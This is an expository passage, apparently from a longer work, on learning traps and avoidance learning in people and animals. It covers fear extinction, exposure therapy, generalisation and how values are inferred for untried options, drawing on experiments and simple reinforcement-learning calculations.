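If people fall into the trap because they explore too little, a group that explores more should escape it more often. Liquin and Gopnik tested this in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (2022), using a child-friendly version of the game. Players saw 16 wooden blocks, one at a time, and chose whether to put each on a machine. Each block had black or white spots or stripes, and one of the four combinations was bad. Putting a good block, called a "zaff", on the machine earned a star or sticker, and putting a bad one on it lost two.

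In their first study, only 10 percent of 42 adults gave answers that fitted the correct rule at the end, and 69 percent followed a one-feature rule. In the second, 70 percent of 64 children aged four to seven gave the correct rule. But the researchers had excluded another 31 children whose answers did not match what they had seen, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the adults'.

The third study compares children and adults more fairly because it used the same exclusion rules for its 64 children and 45 adults. Four- and five-year-olds tried 89 percent of the good blocks, six- and seven-year-olds 77 percent, and adults 70 percent. Compared with adults, the younger children had about ten times the odds of learning the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule, and the older children had over three times the odds.

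The researchers also asked players to guess whether each of the first four blocks was good, after they had chosen but before they saw the result. Children and adults made similar guesses. But when they expected a block to be bad, the younger children tried it anyway about 76 percent of the time, the older children 29 percent, and the adults 6 percent. Almost all the children had correctly answered a question about what they would lose by trying a bad block, so few of them can have thought there was no penalty.

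The children did not win more for it. The younger ones finished with an average of 8.75 stickers and the older ones with 10.53, while the adults averaged 11.16 stars. The adults' caution makes more sense in such a short game, because each kind of block appeared only four times. Discovering a kind of good block that a one-feature rule leaves out could earn at most four stars, while a failed test lost two. Testing a block at the first opportunity was therefore worthwhile only if the player thought it had more than a one in three chance of being good. In a longer game, the same discovery would earn stars many more times, so a test would be worthwhile at much lower odds.

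In the fourth study, Liquin and Gopnik told 64 four- and five-year-olds and 70 adults which blocks to test instead of letting them choose. Some tested all four kinds, as a young child typically would, and the others tested only three, which left both rules possible. Among those who tested all four kinds, 59 percent of the children and 43 percent of the adults gave the correct rule, compared with 16 and 6 percent among those who tested three. The evidence therefore had a large effect at both ages, and the researchers found no reliable difference between children and adults who had seen the same evidence.

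The children's advantage was narrower than these figures suggest. They were not reliably better than adults at applying the rule to blocks of a new colour. They also had a memory aid that the adults lacked, because the blocks they had tested stayed on sheets marked with a happy or sad face. This may have helped them answer correctly at the end, but it is less likely to explain why they risked more blocks.

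### What frees people from the trap

Full feedback works well in these games because it shows the player the outcomes of options they avoided. It is rare outside the laboratory. An investor can look up the price of a share they didn't buy, but someone who turns down a job or an invitation, or avoids something they fear, seldom learns how it would have gone. Other remedies have to get the learner to try the avoided option again, and most have had mixed results.

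More time to learn does little to free people from the trap. Hayes, Young and colleagues, in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (2025), cite a study in which fewer than 5 percent of the people who fell into the trap early escaped during a long further period of learning. Lee, Li and Lee (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, also link the trap to a failure to notice when rewards change. For example, a player who avoids all six-legged bees would not find out that the spotted ones had become harmless.

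Better early experience does not reliably prevent the trap. Liu and colleagues made the trap more common by showing dangerous bees early, but showing all the friendly kinds first did not make it rarer than a random order did. They then tested the friendly-first order in two more versions, one with more abstract pictures and one with more dangerous bees in the sequence. It reduced the use of one-feature rules only with the abstract pictures, and it did not increase the use of the correct rule in any of the three versions.

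#### Wider attention

A learner who watches only the legs will not notice that the striped bees are safe, so wider attention might help. Liu and colleagues estimated each person's attention by fitting a learning model to their choices. With contingent feedback, people who had met dangerous bees early divided their attention more unevenly between the two relevant features. But these estimates come from the same choices that reveal the trap, so they can't establish that narrow attention caused the trap. The two probably reinforce each other, since someone who already believes that only legs matter has little reason to look at anything else.

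Attempts to widen attention have had limited success. Rich and Gureckis tried making the outcomes partly random, hiding some features at random, and giving each bee distinctive details. According to Li and colleagues, none of these changes helped people learn the two-feature rule. When fewer people used a one-feature rule, fewer also used the correct two-feature rule, which suggests that the changes mainly made the game harder.

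Watson, Lee and colleagues returned to the question in *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* (2024), with two experiments and 324 participants. Hayes and colleagues describe their success in preventing traps as modest. Wide attention is not enough to learn the correct rule. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who followed neither rule spread their attention about as widely as those who learned the correct one, but often seemed to have trouble learning which combinations of features led to which outcomes.

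#### Frequent losses

Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs. Bees with the one special combination of features now earned players 3 points, and the other three quarters lost them 1. In their first experiment, with 215 adults, 52 percent of the players with these payoffs and contingent feedback used the two-feature rule at the end. The odds of using it rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times higher than with the original payoffs.

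They suggest that losses make people pay more attention. The reversal also changed the kind of mistake a one-feature rule produces. Suppose only six-legged, spotted bees are now good. A player who looks only at legs approaches all the six-legged bees and loses a point on every striped one. The player now overrates these striped bees instead of underrating them, so each mistake produces a loss that can correct the rule. The hot stove effect alone would predict fewer traps here, even if losses did not increase attention.

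In a second experiment with 198 adults, far fewer players again used a one-feature rule when losses were frequent. But only 27 percent learned the two-feature rule this time. To test whether people in the original game avoided bees because they expected most of them to be dangerous, the researchers told some players in advance how many were. This helped a little during learning but had no reliable effect by the final test. Among players with the original payoffs, 37 percent of those told still used a one-feature rule, compared with 41 percent of those not told.

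#### Watching other people

Outside the laboratory, people can often see what others choose without seeing the results. Hayes and colleagues tested whether this is enough to get people out of the trap. In their first experiment, 174 adults played the bee game with contingent feedback, and 32 percent of them fell into the trap. Participants then watched a virtual player decide whether to approach each of 32 bees, but did not see the outcomes. Afterwards, they played the game again.

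Nearly 40 percent of the trapped participants who watched a player use the two-feature rule later learned it. Of those who watched a player use the same one-feature rule they were using, 93 percent stayed with it. People who already knew the correct rule kept it whatever they saw, so participants were not simply copying the player.

In the second experiment, with 150 adults, trapped participants watched a player who used the other one-feature rule. For example, a participant who avoided six-legged bees watched a player who avoided spotted ones. Copying this player would have put them in a different trap, but about 30 percent learned the correct rule. Most likely, they saw someone approach bees they had been avoiding, tried those bees themselves, and earned points that corrected their values. Participants who watched the other rule approached 58 percent of the bees in the last phase, compared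 with 51 percent among those who watched a player use their own rule.

Even so, most of the trapped participants in both experiments stayed trapped. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports a similar result across five experiments. Watching a partner use the best rule helped a significant number of people escape, but most remained trapped.

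*How does social learning affect trapped learners?* (2025) traces much of the difficulty to working out the partner's rule from a series of choices. Trapped learners who correctly inferred the rule almost always adopted it, and mistrust of the partner was not the main obstacle. How people see the choices may matter. In an earlier study by the same group, *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (2024), participants saw each of the partner's choices just after making their own, and the benefit was smaller than in the bee experiments by Hayes and colleagues. Hayes's group suspects that an uninterrupted series of choices makes the rule easier to spot.

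## How avoidance preserves fear

A player who wrongly avoids a harmless bee misses a point and gets no feedback to correct the mistake. When the expected outcome is frightening, the same lack of feedback can preserve a fear long after the danger has gone. In the early 1950s, the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A few seconds after a signal came on, the dog received a strong electric shock. The dogs learned to escape by jumping the barrier, and then to avoid the shock by jumping as soon as the signal came on. When the researchers switched the shock off, the dogs kept jumping, in some cases for hundreds of trials.

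### Missing evidence

A dog that always jumps in time gets no shock, whether or not the shock is still switched on. It could find out that the danger has gone only by staying where it is, but it keeps jumping because it assigns a low value to staying.

Suppose a shock is worth −10 and the effort of a jump −1. The dog has learned both values, has a step size of 0.1, and normally chooses the action with the higher value. After the shock is turned off, the value of staying remains at −10 for as long as the dog keeps jumping. If the dog is distracted and fails to jump, it gets 0 instead of the expected −10. The error is 10, so the value of staying rises by 1 to −9. After 22 of these slips, the value is above −1 and the dog stops jumping. A dog that slips once every 20 trials would need about 440 trials.

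| Cost of a jump | Slips needed | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 140 |
| 1 | 22 | 440 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 880 |
| 0 | No number is enough | Never stops |

A response lasts longer when it takes less effort. If jumping takes no effort, the value of staying approaches 0 but never exceeds it, so the dog never has a reason to stop jumping.

### Theories of avoidance

Orval Mowrer's 1947 two-factor theory was long the leading explanation of how animals learn to avoid. It holds that a dog first learns to fear a signal because a shock follows it. Jumping then takes the dog away from the signal or switches it off, and the drop in fear rewards the jump. Mowrer treated the missing shock as a by-product, since psychologists of the time did not accept that an event that never happened could cause behaviour.

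According to this theory, avoidance should fade once the shock is turned off. The signal is no longer followed by a shock, so the dog should lose its fear, a process psychologists call extinction, and jumping should no longer be rewarded by relief. But *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Solomon's dogs kept jumping at the sound of a buzzer even after the researchers had repeatedly sounded it without a shock. Animals can also learn to avoid a shock when the signal stays on after they respond, so the relief can't come from the signal ending, as the theory usually assumes.

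Another explanation is that safety is itself a reward. The far side of the box predicts the absence of shock, and reaching it may be rewarding even for a dog that is no longer very afraid. Krypotos and colleagues report that animals learn to avoid faster when the response takes them somewhere safe. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006) found some support in people. In *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, they report that a part of the prefrontal cortex that responds to winning money also responds to avoiding a loss. If safety is rewarding, the dog is still rewarded for jumping after the shock is off, so avoidance can last much longer than two-factor theory predicts.

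Safety cues can also preserve the fear itself, an effect psychologists call protection from extinction. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a precursor to temporal-difference learning, the learner adds up the predictions of all the cues present and compares the total with what happens. If the signal predicts −10 and the safety cue +10, the total is 0. When no shock comes, the error is 0, so the signal keeps its value of −10.

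Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed a simpler account in 1973, in which the animal expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Each time it jumps, it confirms that jumping is safe but doesn't test what would happen if it stayed, so it should keep jumping until something prevents it. Peter Lovibond later added that expecting a shock produces the fear. An animal that can avoid the shock should therefore be fairly calm, and become afraid again if it can no longer avoid it.

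#### Reinforcement-learning versions

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) explains a temporal-difference model that Moutoussis published with other colleagues in 2008. The model divides the seconds between a warning signal and a shock into a series of states. During training, the low value of the shock spreads back to the earlier states. Once the animal learns to jump at the signal, the signal's value rises because it now leads to safety. But the animal rarely reaches the later states, so they keep their low values.

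This model predicts that avoidance will slowly fade. Occasionally the animal jumps a little late and finds that nothing bad has happened yet. The value of that later state rises, so the animal waits there more often, and its jumps come later and later until they stop.

The model reproduces an experiment in which rodents first received shocks about ten seconds after a light, with no way to avoid them. The experimenters then made avoidance possible and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals learned to jump quickly. They kept this up for many more trials, but after 270 trials they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

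Another version, the actor–critic model, can explain avoidance that does not fade. The critic estimates the values of states, the actor learns which actions to prefer, and both learn from the same prediction error. Early in training, a jump takes the animal from a low-value state to a safe one. This produces a positive error, similar to the relief in two-factor theory, and strengthens the preference for jumping. Once the animal jumps reliably, the critic learns that the signal leads to safety, and the error falls to zero. An error of zero leaves the preference unchanged, so the animal can go on jumping without fear, whereas two-factor theory predicts that the jump would lose its reward and weaken.

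Avoidance extinguishes at different rates in different animals. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* compares ordinary laboratory rats with an anxiety-prone strain. The anxious rats learned to avoid shocks faster and kept responding during the warning signal for several sessions after the shocks had stopped, while the ordinary rats quickly slowed down.

### Tests in people

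*Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) tested protection from extinction in people. Volunteers learned that certain signals predicted an electric shock and that a simple response would prevent it. The researchers then presented one of the signals without shocks, but let only some participants keep making the response. When the signal later appeared and nobody could make the response, those who had been able to make it earlier were more afraid. Both groups had seen the signal without a shock, but those who could respond could attribute the absence of shocks to their response.

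The researchers compare this to the safety behaviours of people with anxiety disorders, such as carrying a tranquilliser on a flight. A passenger who lands safely with the pills in a pocket may conclude that the pills prevented a panic attack.

Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, asked whether avoidance would return after people had lost most of their fear. In two experiments with 20 young adults each, participants saw a picture of an office with a lamp that turned blue before a shock and yellow when no shock was coming. They then learned that clicking a red button cancelled the shock, and their ratings of danger fell over eight trials with each colour.

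Next, the researchers removed both the button and the shocks. The ratings jumped back up, as Lovibond's theory predicts, and then declined over 8 or 12 trials with the blue lamp, though not completely. When the button came back, participants clicked it less than before, but still more for the blue lamp than for the yellow one. When the button was removed again, they rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than they had at the end of extinction. A few chances to avoid had apparently revived some of the expectation of danger, although skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, showed no clear revival.

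In the second experiment, the button stayed on the screen and the researchers asked participants not to click it. This reduced later clicking more than removing the button had, perhaps because the situation looked the same throughout, but avoidance still returned.

These participants had reason to click, because nobody had told them that the shocks had ended for good and a click carried no penalty, as in the last row of the table above. Neither experiment included a group that skipped extinction, so we can't tell from them how much of the decline in clicking was due to extinction.

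Avoidance should be easier to give up when it means missing out on something else. In two experiments, *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* found that people avoided less when not avoiding could earn them a competing reward, even though they still strongly expected a shock. They took the risk for the reward before their fear had changed, which gave them a chance to learn that the shocks had stopped.

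But avoidance can persist even when it means giving up a reward. Vervliet and Indekeu describe an experiment with hungry rats that could either press a lever for food or stand on a platform that protected them from shocks. The experimenters took away the platform and stopped the shocks, and the rats eventually stopped freezing in fear. When the experimenters then put the platform back, many of the rats' avoidance responses returned, even though the rats lost food by standing on it.

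Habit may explain some persistent avoidance. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, distinguish between avoidance that continues because the animal is still afraid and avoidance that has become automatic. In one study they review, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder avoided more than healthy people did, but only after many avoidance trials. The two groups did not differ in skin conductance, so greater fear was probably not the reason. Correcting a learned value may do little to change behaviour that no longer depends on it.

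### Exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly enters the situation they fear and so gets the experience that avoidance prevents. In exposure with response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the patient also refrains from the actions they usually take to prevent harm, such as washing after touching something dirty. In the example above, holding the dog in place for 22 trials would have the same effect as waiting 440 trials for it to slip.

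Treatment doesn't have to remove the fear completely. In simulations that Moutoussis and colleagues describe, response prevention only had to improve the values of the feared states enough for the learner to start entering them by itself. Further experience could then remove the rest of the fear. Results from animals are broadly consistent with this. According to Vervliet and Indekeu, rats give up avoidance sooner after response prevention than after ordinary extinction, but not immediately. When Solomon and his colleagues blocked their dogs' jumps with a glass barrier, some of the dogs began jumping again after it was removed.

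Two-factor theory led therapists to keep patients in the feared situation until their fear had fallen, because the relief of leaving early might reward escape. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether they left while their fear was high or low. Finding out whether the expected harm occurs may matter more than staying until the fear falls.

A patient can sometimes find this out without entering the situation. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a woman, Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she thought everyone there was well dressed and would mock her clothes. As an experiment, she stood out of sight near one for an hour and recorded what people wore. Most were casually dressed, which gave her the courage to start going in. Like the window onto corridor B, the observation helped only because she could use it to predict what would happen to her.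 Someone whose fear did not depend on an explicit prediction might have had to go inside.

#### Safety behaviours during exposure

Patients who credit a pill or a ritual for their safety may not need to give up every safety behaviour. The evidence that these behaviours undermine exposure is inconsistent, and a patient who is allowed to keep one might agree to enter a situation they would otherwise refuse.

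The effect may depend on how much protection the behaviour offers. In *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, van Uijen and colleagues (2018) compared behaviour that ruled out the threat with behaviour that only reduced it. Behaviour that ruled out the threat prevented extinction in both experiments.

Under the update rule, partial protection could be less harmful than complete protection. Suppose a passenger values a flight at −10 without pills. If they think the pills make panic impossible, they expect 0, and an uneventful flight produces no error. If they expect −4 even with the pills, the same flight produces an error of 4, which can reduce their fear. This is a good reason to give up behaviours that seem to make harm impossible, but a weaker reason to ban everything that makes exposure more comfortable.

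Laboratory research offers limited guidance here because, as *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* points out, most experiments on human fear conditioning give participants no opportunity for avoidance.

### When a visit is not enough

Missing evidence can explain why a fear lasts, but it has trouble explaining why one grows. Moutoussis and colleagues make this point with Bayes' rule. Suppose Susie thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a coffee shop is harmless, and that if it isn't, she will face ridicule on half of her visits. After one visit without ridicule, the probability that it is harmless should be:

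0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

After five such visits it should be 78 percent. Visits she avoids provide no evidence, so if the place is harmless, her fear should stay the same or decline. Yet some people become more anxious even though the disaster they fear never happens. Something must be interfering with what they learn from the visits they do make.

In his 2021 essay *Trapped Priors As A Basic Problem Of Rationality*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests that experience is a mixture of the evidence and what a person already expects. Someone with a strong fear of dogs may therefore find meeting a friendly dog terrifying, which then seems to confirm the fear.

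Suppose the person values meeting a dog at −10, and the expectation makes up 90 percent of the experience. A harmless meeting worth 0 then feels like −9. The error is 1 instead of 10, so with a step size of 0.1 the value rises only to −9.9. It would take 230 harmless meetings to bring the value above −1, compared with 22 if the person experienced them accurately. The fear would stop shrinking only if the expectation determined the whole experience. This also suggests a reason to begin treatment with a photograph or a distant puppy, since a weaker expectation may let the harmless outcome have more influence on the experience.

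In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a mechanism that could stop learning completely. He proposes that a part of the brain learns to predict bodily reactions such as arousal and can also trigger them. If the idea of a spider makes it predict strong arousal, the prediction may cause the arousal and so prove correct. The brain then has no separate signal that the reaction to a harmless garden spider was unwarranted. Byrnes thinks such a fear might survive thousands of encounters, though he allows it can change, especially with carefully designed exposure therapy.

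Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that people may also mistake a harmless outcome for a narrow escape. If a friend took Susie to a coffee shop and she felt anxious, she might conclude that she had almost come to harm. Gamblers can make a similar mistake when a near-win encourages them to continue even though they have lost. Near-wins also produce brain activity much like that of real wins. The researchers hypothesize that anxious people respond to near-losses as they would to real losses, and they propose testing this.

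This does not show that strong fears usually resist experience. Participants in Vervliet and Indekeu's experiments became less afraid within a dozen trials, and exposure therapy is effective overall. But these participants had only a recent fear of a mild shock, and they could easily tell whether the shock had come. It is much harder to be sure that nobody in a coffee shop was silently mocking you. Many patients also fail to respond to exposure therapy or relapse afterwards. Trapped priors could explain some of these cases, but so could habits, safety behaviours that the therapist missed, or learning that did not carry over from the clinic to everyday life.

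## How people value things they have never tried

Someone who has been bitten by an Alsatian may cross the road to avoid a husky, even though no husky has ever hurt them. They place a low value on meeting the husky because it resembles the Alsatian. People also value untried things by association, from what others say or do, by combining memories, and by working out what leads to what. All of these methods can supply a value when no reward has been experienced, but they go wrong in different ways.

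### Similarity

Psychologists measure generalisation by training a person or animal on one stimulus and then testing the response to stimuli that differ from it in small steps. The response usually weakens as the difference grows, and a graph of this decline is called a generalisation gradient. A shallow gradient means the learner applies what it has learned to things that are only loosely similar.

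When a learner has had both good and bad experiences, the gradients around them overlap. Suppose a forager finds berries in seven shades, from 1 (the palest) to 7 (the darkest). Shade 3 is harmless but tasteless and gives a reward of 0, while shade 4 causes a stomach ache and gives a reward of −9. Every value starts at 0. When the forager corrects the value of one shade, the values of shades one step away change by 80 percent as much, those two steps away by 40 percent, and those three steps away by 10 percent.

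The forager eats shades 3 and 4 until the prediction errors for both reach zero. Each stomach ache also lowers the value of shade 3, and later harmless berries raise it again. By the end, the corrections from eating shade 4 add up to −25 and those from eating shade 3 add up to 20.

| Shade | Contribution from eating shade 3 | Contribution from eating shade 4 | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
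| 2 | 16 | −10 | 6 |
| 3 (eaten) | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 4 (eaten) | 16 | −25 | −9 |
| 5 | 8 | −20 | −12 |
| 6 | 2 | −10 | −8 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The forager now has the right value for both shades it has eaten, but it gives the lowest value to shade 5, which it has never eaten. Psychologists call this peak shift. After learning that one stimulus is dangerous and another is safe, a learner can most strongly avoid a stimulus that is even further from the safe one than the dangerous one is. This makes sense if darker berries contain more poison, but if shade 5 is a different and harmless species, the forager will keep avoiding it. The forager also overrates shade 2, but it will probably eat some and discover the mistake.

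Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, looked for this kind of generalisation in people. Twenty-six volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched flower-like shapes that varied in spikiness. Two of the shapes carried an 80 percent chance of a painful shock if the volunteer did nothing. A safe shape lay between these two in spikiness, closer to one than to the other. Pressing an escape button always prevented the shock, but every five presses added one shock at the end of the block, so it made sense to press only for the two dangerous shapes. Another 482 people played an online version in which they lost money instead of being shocked.

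Sometimes the researchers showed a lookalike, a shape slightly more or less spiky than one of the dangerous ones. The lookalikes never led to a shock or a loss, but the scanner group still pressed the button for about 22 percent of them, compared with 4 percent of the safe shapes and 82 percent of the dangerous ones. The online group pressed for 63 percent of the lookalikes, 28 percent of the safe shapes and 83 percent of the dangerous ones.

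Some of these presses must have been mistakes. The researchers had adjusted the lookalikes so that each volunteer in the scanner could tell them from the dangerous shapes only 75 percent of the time. Confusion alone could have produced about as many presses as the scanner group made. In the online group, the researchers could not control how far people sat from the screen or how closely they paid attention.

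Norbury and colleagues fitted three learning models to people's choices to separate confusion from generalisation. In the first, people only confused the shapes. In the second, value also spread from each shape to similar ones. The third allowed value to spread by different amounts from harmful and harmless outcomes, and it fitted best in both groups, though less decisively in the scanner group. People's responses to the lookalikes on either side of a dangerous shape were also lopsided, as expected with peak shift, which confusion alone cannot produce.

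In the best model, the average width of the spread was 0.75 for harm and 0.03 for safety in the scanner group, and 0.70 and 0.06 online. A shock or loss therefore lowered the values of a range of shapes, while a harmless outcome raised the value of the shape on the screen but hardly affected the others. Players of *BeanFest* also generalised more strongly from bad beans than from good ones. A single dog bite could thus put someone off many breeds, and meeting a friendly husky might then do little to change their view of the others.

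The scanner group's avoidance of lookalikes stayed fairly steady in the later blocks. Norbury and colleagues suggest that people who kept escaping missed the chance to learn that the lookalikes were safe. This can explain only part of the avoidance, because the volunteers let almost four in five lookalikes pass without pressing, and nothing bad happened. If learning about safety spreads as narrowly as the model implies, they would have learned about only one shape from each of these trials.

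People who reported more anxiety tended to generalise more widely from losses. In the online group, a one standard deviation increase in anxiety was associated with an 11 percent increase in the width of generalisation for harm, but anxiety had no reliable link with the width for safety. It is unclear whether wide generalisation makes people anxious by giving them more things to fear, or whether anxiety widens generalisation.

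### Association in memory

Two things that look nothing alike can share a value if they have appeared together. The standard test is sensory preconditioning, which *Integrating memories to guide decisions* (Shohamy and Daw, 2015) explains with coloured shapes. A participant first learns that a blue square goes with a grey circle and a yellow square with a white circle. The grey circle then earns money and the white circle earns nothing. When the participant then chooses between the two squares, they tend to pick the blue one, although neither square has earned them anything.

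Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, scanned people's brains to see how value spreads from one item to another. When participants received money for one item, their brains reactivated memories of the item previously paired with it. Later, they were biased towards choosing that second item. Activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, predicted the strength of this bias, and so did its connection with regions that respond to reward.

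Studies of brain damage suggest that the hippocampus helps cause the bias, which a scan cannot show. *The hippocampus is critical for value based decisions guided by dissociative inference* reviews evidence that animals with damage there have trouble linking two things that never appeared together but were each paired with the same third thing.

The value can spread well before anyone has to make a decision. *Memories Can Sway a Decision Long Before It's Made*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes a 2025 experiment in which people saw pictures paired with faces. For example, a football might always appear with a certain face, which later led to a reward. People usually recalled the football as soon as they learned about the reward, and those who did were faster and more accurate when they later had to choose. When several pictures went with the same face, people were more likely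 to wait until the decision to work out which to pick.

Spreading value early saves time, but a learner can't do it for every possible choice, and the stored value may persist after the facts behind it change. For example, if the football stopped appearing with the face, value that had already spread from one to the other could remain.

In this task, the partner's reward takes the place of the missing one. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the two things appeared together. The bakery's customer has good reason to value a shop in another city with the same logo, since it probably sells the same pastries. But the same mechanism could lead someone to distrust a person who happened to be standing next to a thief. *Study links hippocampus with unconscious bias* (Medical Xpress, 2012) suggests that racism could partly stem from unconscious associations of this kind. An experiment with small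 sums of money can show that value spreads through memory, but it cannot measure how much this contributes to prejudice, which also has social causes.

### Options that people turn down

An association does not always pass on value in the same direction. Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, asked people to play art dealers. For each pair of paintings, participants chose the one they expected to do better at auction and wrote down their reasons. They later learned which of their chosen paintings had made a profit, but learned nothing about the ones they rejected.

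The researchers then asked participants to pick the more valuable of two rejected paintings, one passed over for a painting that made a profit and the other for a painting that made nothing. In the main experiment, with 235 participants, people preferred the rejected rival of the unprofitable painting 57 percent of the time. They also guessed that 54 percent of the rivals of unprofitable paintings would have made a profit, compared with 39 percent of the rivals of profitable ones. The same bias appeared in all five experiments, which had 612 participants in total.

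When the painting they chose made a profit, people apparently took this as evidence that the one they rejected would not, and vice versa. Nothing in the instructions linked the two results. The inference would be sound if exactly one painting in each pair made a profit, just as a learner who knows that the rewards in corridors A and B add up to 6 can work out the reward in B from the reward in A. But only 22 of the 235 participants said they had assumed such a rule, and the bias was nearly as large without them.

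Biderman and Shohamy think that comparing two options links them in memory, so that learning about one brings the other to mind. People who remembered the pairs better did show a stronger bias. Sensory preconditioning, by contrast, does not seem to depend on conscious memory of the pairs. However, when the researchers showed some pairs six times instead of twice, people remembered those pairs better but were no more biased about them. Better memory may accompany the bias without causing it, or two showings may be enough to produce the full bias.

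The bias could strengthen or weaken the hot stove effect. A customer who has given up on a bakery and enjoys every visit to the café may come to think even less of the bakery without eating another pastry there. After a bad visit to the café, the customer could think better of the bakery and go back, and another pastry could then correct the value they give it.

### Warnings and examples

Most people avoid high-voltage cables even though they have never been shocked by one. They have heard or seen enough to assign a very low value to touching one.

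Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015), in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, tested how far such avoidance spreads. Fifty adults first learned that a grey circle of one size predicted an electric shock and a grey circle of another size did not. The researchers then told half of them that they could cancel a shock by clicking on the circle when a black border appeared, and let them practise. The other half had no practice but watched a four-minute film of a man cancelling shocks this way.

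Everyone then saw the two original circles and three of intermediate size. The researchers gave no more shocks but did not tell people this. The table shows how often people clicked when they had the chance.

| Circle | Told about the click | Watched the film |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40% | 30% |
| Closest in size to the safe one | 30% | 44% |
| Middle | 40% | 46% |
| Closest in size to the dangerous one | 60% | 64% |
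| Dangerous | 62% | 72% |

Both groups clicked more for circles close in size to the dangerous one, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. The comparison is rough, since each group had only 25 people and each person had two chances to click for each circle. People also clicked fairly often for the safe circle, probably because clicking carried no penalty.

People can avoid harmless things that resemble a dangerous one, even when doing so makes a reward less likely. In an earlier experiment that Cameron and colleagues describe, participants played farmers who could take a short or a long route to their fields. The short route guaranteed a harvest but led to a shock if a dangerous circle was on the screen. The long route was always safe but made a harvest less likely. When the circle was harmless, participants took the long route more often the more it resembled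 the dangerous one, and so gave up part of their harvest unnecessarily.

Cameron's participants had felt shocks from the dangerous circle, so instruction and observation taught them only what to do about it. Other research shows that people can also learn the fear itself from others. Cameron and colleagues cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received shocks while looking at an angry face, others watched someone else receive them, and the rest were told to expect them. All three groups showed similar skin-conductance responses to the face.

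Another person's experience or advice can substitute for a reward that the learner has never had. It is by far the best source of information about an action like stepping off a cliff. But the other person may be mistaken or have different tastes, and a learner who heeds a false warning also avoids the experience that would show it was false. Generalisation makes this worse, because the learner may also avoid similar things that nobody has warned them about.

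### Building a value from parts

A person may remember nothing similar to a new dish and have nobody to ask about it. Shohamy and Daw give the example of tea-jelly. Someone reading the name on a menu for the first time can hardly have a stored value for it, but knows what tea and jelly are like.

Shohamy and Daw discuss a brain-imaging experiment that tested whether people evaluate a dish they have never tried by recalling its ingredients. The researchers devised 13 mixtures of two familiar foods, including pesto with Nutella and olive with strawberry. Nineteen people saw the mixtures but could not taste or smell them. In the scanner, they imagined a mixture shortly after imagining either one of its ingredients or an unrelated food.

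The method works because a brain region usually responds less when the same neurons become active twice in quick succession. When people imagined tea-jelly, activity in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex was lower if they had just imagined tea than if they had just imagined avocado. Imagining the mixture had apparently reactivated the neurons that represent tea. Early in the session, imagining tea also reduced the prefrontal response to jelly, which suggests combining the two foods in imagination had linked them in memory.

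Another 19 people, who tasted each mixture once before the scan, showed fewer signs than the first group of assembling the mixtures from memories of the ingredients. The difference was clear in the hippocampus, but only borderline in the prefrontal cortex for the link between a mixture and its ingredients. In the first group, who had not tasted the mixtures, these signs faded as the session went on. One taste, or repeated imagining, seems to have given people a memory of the mixture itself, so they no longer had to assemble it each time.

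People who had tasted the mixtures and people who had not gave them average values that did not differ reliably. But this is weak evidence that the imagined values were accurate, because the groups were small and consisted of different people, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. A better test would be to have the same people value a mixture before and after tasting it.

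When someone builds a value in this way, they use memories of the parts in place of experience of the whole, so they can miss whatever the combination itself adds. For example, a player in the bee game might have approached only six-legged striped bees and two-legged spotted bees, all of them friendly. The player would then expect a six-legged spotted bee to be safe too, although it is the only dangerous kind in the game.

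The method also fails if the memories are missing. Shohamy and Daw note that patients with severe amnesia have trouble imagining future events as well as remembering past ones, and that both activities engage the hippocampus in healthy people.

### Working out what leads to what

The customer who guesses that an alley comes out beside the bakery only has to work out where the alley leads, not imagine a new taste. Researchers can study this kind of inference in rats using sensory preconditioning. The rats hear sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D. The experimenters then give them food after B but not after D. When the rats later hear A, they look for food, even though food has never followed that sound.

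In *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values* (2012), Jones, Esber and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, before this final test. The rats still looked for food when they heard B, whose value they had learned directly, but they lost their usual extra response to A. Jones and colleagues conclude that the region is essential when an animal has to infer a value, but not when a stored value is enough.

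In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different method of inactivation. Six control rats searched for food more after A than after C. Eight rats with an inactivated orbitofrontal cortex did not reliably distinguish A from C, though they still responded more to B than to D. The groups are small, but the result is more convincing because it agrees with the earlier one.

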